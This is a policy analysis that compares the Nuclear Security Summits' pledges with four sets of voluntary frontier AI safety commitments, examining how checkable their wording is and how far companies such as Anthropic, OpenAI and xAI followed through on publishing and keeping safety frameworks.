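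The 2016 announcement also included a pledge that Japan would convert a similar assembly at Kyoto University to low-enriched fuel and then send the assembly's HEU to the United States.

### Counting what was delivered

The best-known figure for the series is that countries had met about 90 per cent of their 2010 pledges by the Seoul summit. It appears in an April 2012 speech (Scoop, 2012) and is based on the participants' own progress reports. Two Washington groups, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, made a separate count from public documents. They found that about 60 per cent of the pledges were complete after one year (Arms Control Association, 2011) and about 80 per cent by February 2012 (Cann, Davenport and Balza, 2012). The groups' 2016 retrospective nevertheless gives "more than 90 percent".

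The 80 and 90 per cent figures can both be right. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* counts 67 pledges, so the difference is about seven, and countries may have finished several in the last weeks before Seoul. But Canada's return of spent fuel was due to run until 2018, and France and the United States had not ratified the treaties they had promised to. Countries would have had to finish nearly all the other pledges for the 90 per cent figure to be right. The 80 per cent figure is safer, because outsiders compiled it and explained how.

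The White House counted over 260 national pledges from the first three summits and said countries had implemented more than three quarters of them. It counted nearly 90 more in 2016. These figures come from the host government, whose president had started the series.

Some pledges required little or nothing new. According to the 2016 retrospective, governments could include actions they had "recently completed". Chile had finished removing all 18 kg of its HEU in March 2010, a month before the first summit, and Britain had ratified a nuclear terrorism treaty the previous September. Both counted as 2010 pledges. Kazakhstan promised only to consider opening a training centre, and Cann found no sign that it had done even that. Poland sent back more than 450 kg of spent HEU fuel in October 2010 but had not listed this among its publicised pledges. Belarus openly kept HEU it had promised to return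 to Russia, but that promise was not on the published list of summit pledges.

The physical results are more impressive. According to Cann, Davenport and Parker, by early 2016 countries had removed or eliminated more than 1,500 kg of HEU and separated plutonium, and twelve more countries had become free of HEU. The White House instead counted fourteen countries and Taiwan. But Loukianova lists Taiwan among the places that cleared out their stocks between 1992 and 2009, so the White House count seems to include at least one success from before the summits began.

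The number of countries holding weapons-usable nuclear material gives a rough test of whether the summits made a difference. It fell from over fifty in the early 1990s to 32 in 2010, or about one country a year. During the summits it fell to 24 by the end of 2015, or nearly one and a half a year. After that the pace slowed to about one country every four years, with 22 left in the index published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that campaigns on nuclear dangers (NTI, 2023). A modest rise in pace during the summits and a sharp drop afterwards is what one would expect if the summits had sped things up. But a simpler explanation for part of the slowdown is that the easy cases had gone first, and that nine of the remaining holders have nuclear weapons and were never going to give up all their material.

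More countries also ratified a nuclear security treaty amendment during the summit years. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally covered only material in international transport. In 2005, states agreed an amendment to extend it to domestic storage and use, but at first too few ratified the amendment for it to take effect. Only 18 summit participants had ratified it before 2010, and 26 more did so by early 2016. It entered into force on 8 May 2016, two years later than leaders had aimed for in Seoul.

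About three quarters of the 35 participants that had not yet ratified did so, but countries outside the summits were ratifying too. The White House counted over 80 new ratifications worldwide since 2009, so more than 50 must have come from the roughly 140 countries that never attended. The higher rate among participants suggests that the summits helped, but participants also had the most nuclear material and therefore the most reason to ratify.

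On the whole, the evidence suggests that the summits accelerated work already under way. American officials had the programme, the money and the contacts before 2009, and the summits added deadlines and an audience. Argentina is a typical case. According to the White House's *Downblending in Argentina*, the American and Argentine governments had worked together for years and removed over 40 kg of HEU before Argentina eliminated the last 4 kg or so in time for the 2016 summit. Acceleration can matter a great deal. Ukraine finished removing its HEU in 2012, two years before the conflict over Crimea, and the removal might never have happened if it had been planned for 2015.

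### What the summits could not reach

In The Hague, governments declared the four-year goal of securing "all vulnerable nuclear material" a success. Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit* concluded in 2016 that they had fallen short. Whether they met the goal depends largely on what that phrase included.

In practice the pledges covered civilian material, but 83 to 85 per cent of the world's stock is military. The 2010 communiqué did mention material in weapons, and the Dutch hosts tried to give it more attention in 2014, without concrete results. In 2016 some governments drafted a statement in which each would describe its own steps to protect military stocks. NTI reported that several countries would not sign "even this modest statement".

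The participants also never agreed how secure nuclear material has to be. Bunn noted in 2014 that no global rule required a country with bomb material to guard it to any minimum level. The nearest thing to such a rule was a gift basket from the Hague summit, in which 35 states promised to meet the intent of the IAEA's recommendations and accept periodic reviews by foreign experts. In October 2014 its sponsors turned it into an IAEA circular that any country could join. China joined in 2016 and India just afterwards (Bunn 2016, *The Nuclear Security Summit*), but Russia and Pakistan did not.

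Russia had dropped out. In late 2014 its government announced that it would not help prepare the next summit, citing doubts about the meeting's "added value". Loukianova considers the quarrel over Ukraine a likelier reason. Russia's absence mattered in practice because it has one of the two largest stocks of weapons-usable material and had taken back much of the HEU that other countries gave up. Its long-running security cooperation with the United States ended that December.

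CSIS attributes both the early enthusiasm and Russia's exit to everybody seeing the series as Obama's. In his first years, governments with little previous interest in the subject brought gifts so they could be photographed with him. When Russia's relations with Washington soured, nuclear security suffered too. American officials had offered to let Russia host the second summit, but nothing came of it. CSIS compares the summits with another nuclear terrorism initiative, which the United States and Russia chaired jointly and Russia did not leave. One comparison cannot prove that a shared chair would have kept Russia at the summits, but sharing one is a sensible precaution.

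### After 2016

The organisers had never meant the series to be permanent, and they prepared for its end. At the last summit the leaders adopted action plans for the United Nations, the IAEA, Interpol and two partnerships against the spread of dangerous materials. Pomper (2016), in *After NSS glamour, sustainability questions linger*, thought these plans largely restated what the bodies already intended to do, and Bunn agreed. Both put more hope in a new Nuclear Security Contact Group, in which officials would continue to meet at least once a year. Accounts of its founding membership range from 29 to 40 states, and countries outside the series could also join. The group could pass information between capitals, but a meeting of officials could not recreate the pressure on a president to have something to announce.

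The IAEA's ministerial conferences replaced the leaders' meetings. The conferences had begun in 2013 with 125 countries and 34 ministers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security*. CSIS reports that in December 2016, states that had not been invited to the summits refused to build on the summits' conclusions, which left the ministers' statement weak. Diplomats from summit countries learned to avoid mentioning the summits in new proposals. Ministers adopted a declaration in 2020, but *States Discuss Nuclear Security at IAEA* (Davenport 2024) reported in May 2024 that Iran's objection had blocked the next one. The two presiding countries issued their own statement instead.

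Yet the 2024 conference had record attendance. The IAEA's *Securing Our Future* reports over 2,000 participants from 142 countries. As at the AI summits, countries agreed on less as more of them attended. The cause is clearer in the nuclear case, because the IAEA needed everyone's consent, whereas the organisers of the Nuclear Security Summits had never invited Iran.

NTI's Nuclear Security Index, first published in 2012, is the best long-run measure of what governments do. NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* reports that the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points in the 2023 edition, the first such fall in the index's history. NTI's *Revitalize Nuclear Security Confidence Building* shows that scores for reassuring other countries, for instance by inviting foreign reviewers, fell in 21 countries with nuclear facilities and rose in seven.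 This was partly due to the pandemic, which stopped all of the IAEA's expert reviews in 2020. Five were planned for 2023, close to the record of six.

A newer edition of the index, with data into 2026, is bleaker about the major powers. NTI's *What does nuclear security leadership look like?* describes the countries most responsible for nuclear security as "retreating", and the index records declines in both the United States and Russia. NTI also identifies new leaders. According to its *What the data shows*, Australia, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have all paid into the IAEA's security fund since 2023 and sent ministers to the 2024 conference.

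The end of the summits does not explain all of this. The rift with Russia began while they were still running, and seven years passed between the last summit and the first recorded decline. Some results lasted. Uranium that had left a country stayed out, and the treaty amendment remained in force. NTI found in 2023 that world stocks of HEU were still slowly shrinking as the norm against civilian use took hold. Performance slipped in work that needed continued attention, the tasks governments must repeat every year, such as inviting inspectors, paying for guards and updating rules.

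### Nuclear material and AI

That pattern is discouraging for AI, where most of the pledges concern continuing conduct. A country can get rid of its HEU once, and others can check the shipment by weighing it. A developer that promises to test its models for dangerous abilities has to repeat the tests for each new model and update them as models change. It also can't remove the danger by sending a model elsewhere, because a model is a set of files that others can copy. The closest equivalent to a removal in AI is probably a decision not to build or release a system, which can later be reversed.

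The nuclear and AI summits also differ in who owns what the pledges cover. A Japanese state agency owned the Fast Critical Assembly, so Abe could order the agency to carry out his promise about it. Leaders at an AI summit mostly cannot do that, because private companies own the frontier models. They need either promises from the companies, as at Seoul in 2024, or a law.

The nuclear summits could also draw on existing treaties and an existing agency. Countries could still join two treaties, so a leader with no other pledge to offer could promise to ratify one. The IAEA had written the guidance, ran the expert reviews and was able to take over the summits' work in 2016. The AI summits began without a treaty or an agency of that kind, and no single body would be the obvious one to continue their work if they ended.

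The financial incentives also differ. Hardly anyone made much money from using HEU in research reactors. Owners could usually switch to low-enriched fuel, and the United States often helped with the cost. Ukraine expected over $60 million in assistance. A frontier AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival, and nobody has offered to cover that loss.

The summits achieved little on material that had commercial or military value. The reprocessing industry produces civilian plutonium, and the leaders in The Hague asked only that states keep stocks to a minimum "consistent with national requirements". By 2023 those stocks were growing rapidly, mainly because of commercial reprocessing. No common standard covered military stocks.

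Frontier AI has commercial value, and governments increasingly treat it as a strategic asset, so it has more in common with the plutonium and the warheads than with the research reactors. AI summits do have one advantage, because a few companies in a few countries build nearly all the most capable models, whereas the nuclear summits had to persuade more than fifty governments, many of which had only a few kilograms of nuclear material. A pledge that bound those companies would cover most of the danger, if someone could get them to make and keep it.

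## How the pledges are worded

Japan's promise to clear out the Fast Critical Assembly was easy to check, partly because the two leaders specified all of the material at one named facility. Kazakhstan's promise to consider opening a training centre was much harder to check, since a government can consider something without leaving any evidence.

AI companies have made four main sets of joint pledges: at the White House in July 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in New Delhi in February 2026, and at the White House again in September 2026. Five questions help to show how much of any clause an outsider could check:

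1. Who must act?
2. What exactly must they do?
3. By when?
4. What evidence will show that they have done it?
5. What happens if conditions change?

Drafters usually make clear who must act. They more often fail to say what would count as evidence of compliance, so a company can keep its promise in full and have no agreed way to prove it. They also tend to forget that conditions change. Suppose a developer promises to run a particular test on every model, and two years later every model passes it. Without a rule for revising the promise, the developer must break it or keep running a useless test.

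### The Seoul text, clause by clause

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in the copy kept by AGORA, consist of eight numbered clauses under three outcomes. The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage risks, and it has five clauses:

- Clause I: assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- Clause II: set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close a model comes to them.
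- Clause III: explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds.
- Clause IV: set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme case, do not develop or deploy the model.
- Clause V: keep investing in the ability to do all of this.

The second outcome, accountability, has only one clause, VI, which commits companies to follow the first five and to assign people and resources to doing so. The third outcome is transparency. Clause VII is the promise to report publicly, with its exceptions for risk and commercial secrets. Clause VIII commits companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess their risks and their adherence to their own frameworks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

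The companies also affirmed a list of "current best practices", which covers the same eight subjects as the White House commitments of 2023, in the same order. The thresholds, the promise to stop and the deadline were new.

The deadline for publishing a safety framework is the easiest part of the pledge to check. The text names the companies, what they must publish and the summit by which they must publish it, so anyone could have checked online on the morning the Paris summit opened. But the deadline applies only to publication, and the text sets no date for anything a company does with its framework afterwards, including publishing a second edition. The organisations that joined just before Paris had three days to meet the deadline, and any company that joined after the summit would have had no deadline.

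The promise to define intolerable risk is looser. The text does not define "severe" or "intolerable". Each company sets its own thresholds and may base them on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, its safeguards or where people will use the model. The text adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who should be able to do so. A threshold that only the company's staff can assess, using data that only they have, would arguably meet this requirement.

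Under the pledges, companies "will" set thresholds but only "should" explain how they chose them and give examples of intolerable situations. An outsider would need both the explanation and the examples to judge whether a threshold is sensible. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight clauses, once to qualify whether a company takes its home government's advice on thresholds. Cann complained about this phrase, among others, in the nuclear communiqués.

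### The promise to stop

Clause IV contains the strongest promise in any of the four texts. Companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below their thresholds. Each company decides when this applies, because it sets the threshold and judges how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards reduce the danger enough. This is explicit in the clause, which lets companies go ahead only if "they assess" that the remaining risk is below the threshold.

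Suppose Corvane, the imaginary developer from earlier, and a rival called Telmark each finish an equally capable model. Both models can guide a trained biologist, but not a beginner, through making a dangerous virus, and neither company has a safeguard that works. Corvane holds its model back because it set its threshold at help to trained biologists. Telmark set its threshold at help to beginners, so it releases its model. Both companies have kept the same promise, but a trained biologist with bad intentions can now get help from Telmark's model.

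The word "develop" raises a problem of timing because companies commit to assessing risks before and during training only "as appropriate". A company that waits until training is over may find that it has already built a model it promised not to build, and can then only stop working on it and decline to release it. "Deploy" is also unclear, because the text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not deployment. A company that used a dangerous model only for its own research could argue that it had never deployed it.

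Each company therefore decides for itself whether its model counts as frontier AI, which risks are severe, when safeguards are adequate, which outsiders are "trusted actors" and what is too sensitive to publish. The promise still has some force despite this wide discretion. Once Telmark has published a threshold, outsiders can compare it with Corvane's and ask why Telmark's is weaker. They can also judge Telmark's later releases by that threshold, unless Telmark has publicly lowered it first.

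### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the first of these texts on 21 July 2023 (WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, 2023). Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

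The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight promises. Companies commit to red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, and to work toward sharing information about risks. They promise to invest in protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model), to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images. They also promise to publish reports on new models, prioritise research on harms to society, and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change. Several of these promises don't specify an amount, so a company could meet the wording of the security pledge by spending very little.

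The reporting promise is the best of the eight. For every significant new public release within scope, the company promises to publish a report covering the safety evaluations it ran, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial tests. This promise applies to each new model, whereas the Seoul deadline fell only once. The company still decides which releases are significant and which dangerous capabilities it can responsibly disclose.

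The promise on AI-generated content applies only to systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", and the text sets no date for developing one. Each company therefore controls its own deadline and can release systems without watermarks until it has built the watermarking system.

The scope is also ambiguous. Where the promises mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which is illustrated by models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the threshold is fixed and nearly every leading model since then exceeds it. If the threshold moves with the industry, these promises don't cover a new model that only matches the leading one. The Seoul commitments closed this gap by including models that match the leaders.

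The 2023 text is unusually clear about when its promises end. The companies intend them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, although the text does not specify whose regulations. It has no risk thresholds and no promise to stop.

### The New Delhi commitments

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments have a similar title to the Seoul commitments but cover a different subject. The companies made one pledge about data on how people use AI and another about testing models in more languages and settings. Neither pledge deals with weapons, loss of control or any other severe risk. TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with four Indian developers.

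Accounts of the usage pledge differ on whether companies promised to publish anything, which determines what outsiders could check. Fortune reported that companies agreed to analyse and publish anonymised, aggregated insights. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* reports that they will "work to generate evidence" for policy on jobs, skills and productivity. Under the IANS wording, a company could keep its promise by briefing a minister privately, or could still be working on the evidence years later.

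The announcement left the testing pledge vague. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw introduced two commitments on 19 February but then read out four, the last three of which were versions of the testing pledge. He mentioned no date, language or number of tests. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* adds that participants keep flexibility in choosing tools and evaluation methods.

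That flexibility matters because the available tests are poor. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcomed the testing pledge but feared it could become a "box-checking exercise". They cite a Microsoft Research survey showing that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark, or standard test. A company could also translate an English health test into an Indian language and miss the questions that Indian patients are likely to ask about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most of the West. On a generous reading of the pledge, the company would still have kept it. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed results periodically and evaluators to be independent of the companies.

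### The White House Accord and its December dates

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page text. Its full title, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump called it "morally binding", and it is not legally enforceable. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

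1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

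This is firmer than Seoul in one respect, because a company either has an auditor and a board committee or does not, whereas at Seoul the companies only had to explain how they involved outsiders, if they did. But under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If Corvane's control is a weekly review of its models' activity logs, an auditor can truthfully confirm that the review takes place every week, even though a model could do serious damage in an hour. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing.

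The four layers also include no thresholds, no promise to stop and no duty to publish. The auditor's findings go to the board committee. The text also had no deadlines in September.

Nine weeks later, on 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies, and the White House then announced dates for several steps. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, reported the details.

| Date | Step | Wording |
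|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | "will aim" |

"Committed" and "will aim" are the White House's own words, while "agreed" comes from the news report. A company without minimum standards on 1 February 2027 will have broken a commitment. "Will aim", the weakest of the three verbs, applies to the board committee meeting, which is the only step in which anyone reviews whether the company has complied. If the committee has not met by that date, the company can reply that it aimed to hold the meeting and did not manage it.

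The other steps are also modest. By the end of December, a company needs to have hired an auditor and announced a process, but the audit doesn't have to be complete or the controls running. The company can write the minimum standards itself. The dates come from a government statement about the companies rather than a new text that they signed.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as writing that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. It does add a little, because from 1 January 2027 a journalist can ask each of the six companies whether it has hired an auditor, and a company that refuses to answer will look bad.

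### The four texts side by side

| Question | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | 7 companies, then 8 more | 16 companies, later others | Global and Indian developers | 6 companies |
| What exactly? | Eight promises, including red-teaming and reports | Set thresholds, manage risks, publish a framework | Share usage data, test in more languages | Set up four layers of control |
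| By when? | At once, with no deadlines | Framework by the Paris summit | No date announced | No date at first, then two dates for four steps |
| What evidence? | A public report on each significant new model | The published framework | Published insights, in Fortune's account | Reports to a board committee |
| What if conditions change? | Pledges end when similar regulation begins | Companies may change approach and must publish why | Companies choose their tools and methods | Steps may become law "over time" |
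| Any promise to stop? | No | Yes, at the company's own threshold | No | No |

The wording has not steadily improved. In 2023 the companies promised a public report on each new model, in 2024 thresholds and a deadline, and in 2026 an outside auditor. A text that combined all of these would be much stronger than any of the four, and leading companies have already accepted each part of it once.

### Rewriting a vague clause

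Clause I of the Seoul text includes a sentence on outside testing. In assessing risks, companies "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". An outsider who wanted to check this would run into trouble with almost every word:

- "Should" leaves it unclear whether a company that does not do this has broken anything.
- "Consider" describes something that happens in people's heads. A company could read a report, ignore it and still have considered it.
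- "External" could mean a university laboratory or a contractor that depends on the company for its income.
- "As appropriate" lets the company decide when the sentence applies.
- The sentence has no date, no minimum amount of testing and no duty to show anyone the results.

A version that two outsiders could check might read:

> Before it first offers a general-purpose model under a new name or version number, the company will give an outside evaluator at least 20 working days of access to that model. The company must own no part of the evaluator. The evaluator will test whether the model can help a user make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. On the day of release, the company will publish the evaluator's name, the first and last days of access, and the evaluator's own summary of its findings. Only the evaluator may remove details from the summary, and only because they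 are dangerous. A release that does not meet these terms is a breach. The company may change the terms with 90 days' public notice.

Suppose Corvane releases a model and the published dates show 15 working days of access. An outsider who admires Corvane and one who distrusts it would both have to conclude that it broke the clause. Under the original sentence, the admirer could say that Corvane had considered outside results, the critic could reply that three weeks was too short to learn much, and the text would not settle who was right.

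The new version has limits, since even a fully checkable pledge can do little for safety. The twenty-day figure is arbitrary. Corvane could avoid the clause by updating a model without changing its name, or by using it only inside the company. It could also publish an alarming summary and release the model anyway, because the clause covers testing but not what the company does with the results.

### The case for loose wording

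Supporters of loose wording argue that it brings in more companies. This is plausible for thresholds, since Zhipu.ai, Samsung and the large American developers work under different governments and would probably not have agreed on a common definition of intolerable risk in May 2024. But the argument does not extend to everything else. The Seoul text included a deadline, thresholds and a promise to stop, which the 2023 text lacked, yet sixteen companies accepted it, compared with fifteen for the earlier text. The sixteen included all seven of the original White House companies.

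Vague wording was evidently not enough to bring Microsoft and Amazon into the accord. It had no deadlines or thresholds when the companies signed it, but only six did. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the White House meeting and did not sign, although both companies had signed in 2023 and at Seoul. They may have had reasons unrelated to the wording, and the White House may not have asked everyone in the room.

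A company that promises to use a specific method in 2024 can reserve the right to change it, since it may know a better one by 2026. This gives it the room to learn that loose wording is also supposed to leave. The Seoul companies reserved this right when they agreed to publish any changes with their reasons, which leaves a record others can learn from. If a company promises only to do what is appropriate, it can change its practice without anyone noticing, so others can't learn from the change.

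A better reason for general wording is that the science is immature. In 2023 the White House text described safety evaluations as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the Seoul companies cited the "evolving state of the science". If researchers cannot yet measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon, a numerical limit on that help would be falsely precise, and a pledge can reasonably stay general about how much risk is too much.

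Even without a theory of dangerous capabilities, a pledge can specify when a company must hire an auditor and whether it must publish the auditor's name. The accord's signatories set no dates in September but had dates for four steps in December. The difference was that officials and companies met during those nine weeks to discuss implementation, which they could have done before the signing.

Precise wording also has drawbacks. Companies may do the countable part of a promise and neglect its purpose, as Bhatia and colleagues feared in New Delhi. Breaking a specific public promise may also carry more legal risk than breaking a vague one. Competitors who draft precise limits together also face antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards may create this risk,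 and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

A government could reduce that last danger by drafting the precise terms itself and inviting each company to accept them separately, so that the companies would not all have to agree at once. An AI summit could adopt the "gift basket" model from the nuclear summits. Everyone would sign a general text, and willing companies would also sign a stricter one that sets dates and names evaluators.

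## What companies did after pledging

Two of the four texts, the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, are old enough for outsiders to have checked what the companies did afterward.

A company can fail to keep its pledge by not publishing the promised document, publishing one without the promised contents, or writing a good one and then ignoring it. Outsiders can easily check whether the document exists. Following it matters far more for safety, but outsiders mostly find out whether it is being followed only when keeping the promise conflicts with the company's other interests.

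### Who published a safety framework

Sixteen companies promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, and four more joined them later. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of the published frameworks. METR introduced the idea in 2023 and presumably wants it to succeed, but a list of published documents leaves little room for bias.

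| What the company published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| A framework after Seoul, by early 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| A draft in February 2025, a final version in August | xAI |
| A framework later in 2025 | NVIDIA |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

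Around the time of the deadline, ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a safety policy, if xAI's draft counts. An early copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists those ten and Magic, a start-up that signed after Seoul. By December 2025, NVIDIA had also published a policy, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve of the twenty signatories. None of the original signatories that missed the deadline had published one by then.

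IBM and Samsung are hard to classify. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on the user's device. METR treats neither document as a framework for severe risks. A more generous count would include both, bringing the total to twelve of the original sixteen companies.

The total does not seem to have changed since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, still advises Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish a full framework. Some of the six companies without a framework may think they have fallen too far behind the frontier for the pledge to apply. Mistral and Z.ai would find that hard to argue, since the Institute grades both among its nine leading developers.

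The easiest promise to check had a fixed date and let companies choose the contents, and about 60% of them kept it. That is well below the 80% that outside groups found for the first nuclear summit pledges after two years, although those pledges included some work that governments had already finished.

### What the frameworks contain

The Midas Project (2025), a technology industry watchdog, graded the original sixteen companies nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six of the ten were probably the companies with no framework, so about four, including Meta and xAI, had published a document that fell short. No company got higher than a B-, and six got an F.

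According to METR's December 2025 comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks have capability thresholds, with Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA the exceptions. Nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all three elements. By this count, six of the twenty signatories had published the core of what they promised. METR counts a condition as present however loosely the company worded it.

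*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research group SaferAI, is the most detailed grading. It scores each of the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them and who is in charge, with each area counting for a quarter of the total. The researchers published a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company can look up why it lost marks.

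Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic highest, at 34%, and OpenAI second, at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The scores are very low, but the researchers describe their benchmark as aspirational, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that airlines and reactor operators developed over decades.

A company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion from its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Each of those provisions is already in some company's framework, so it is hard to argue that no company could reasonably commit to them. However, companies far from the frontier may find it easier to promise things they don't expect to have to do, so the 54% may slightly overstate what is feasible. The gap is widest in governance, where the company would score 75% against a median of 20%. Appointing a risk officer or an internal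 auditor requires no scientific breakthrough, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

On some criteria, no company offered much for the others to copy. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could verify. Nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%, because most companies describe research they hope to do. None committed to letting outside testers publish their findings without interference.

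Stelling and colleagues graded only the text of the frameworks, so a careful company with a short document would score lower than a careless one with a long document. They disclose that they helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%, but their involvement is still a reason to give that score less weight.

In a broader assessment by the Future of Life Institute, seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey. Each expert decides how much weight to give the indicators. In July 2026, Anthropic got a C+ overall, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C. For safety frameworks alone, grades ranged from a B- for Anthropic to an F for DeepSeek and Mistral, with OpenAI at C+. Z.ai, which signed at Seoul and published no framework, got the same D- as Alibaba, which never signed. The Institute attributes both grades largely to Chinese regulation.

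*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) points out that the Institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Four of the nine companies, including xAI and Mistral, did not answer the survey. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights for others to adapt and inspect. The complaint may be fair for some indicators, but Meta has both released weights and published a safety framework.

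Both gradings place Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks at the top. They place Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite order, mainly because Stelling and colleagues mark down discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which Google DeepMind uses a lot.

### Frameworks that got weaker

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were grading them, and both lost marks. One of them, xAI, committed in February 2025 to having outside teams test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately into a statement that it may do so.

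Google DeepMind's second version set a threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. In the third version, the company removed that example, replaced the names of the three internal councils that reviewed decisions with "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. The third version also has some additions, and the Future of Life Institute praises its coverage of manipulation and of models used inside the company.

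Weaker wording does not prove weaker practice, since a company may simplify a document while its staff become more careful. But the Seoul companies had promised to publicly explain the reasons for changes in their approach, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these. If that finding is right, both companies fell short of their promise, though a page of explanation would have been enough to keep it.

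### The White House pledges, scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divided the eight promises into 30 pieces, taken word for word from the text, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. For example, a company got the point for empowering its trust and safety team if it publicly identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

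Two researchers scored each item separately, using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024 and excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Two people tossing coins would agree on about half, so 76% is not very high. The researchers attribute the disagreement partly to the vagueness of the commitments.

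The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Nine companies scored between 37% and 53%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen at zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores.) They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is surprising because such rewards are of little use unless people know about them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

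Companies scored highest on watermarking and related methods, with an average of 92%. This average is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and automatically received full marks. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, which was still the highest for any promise.

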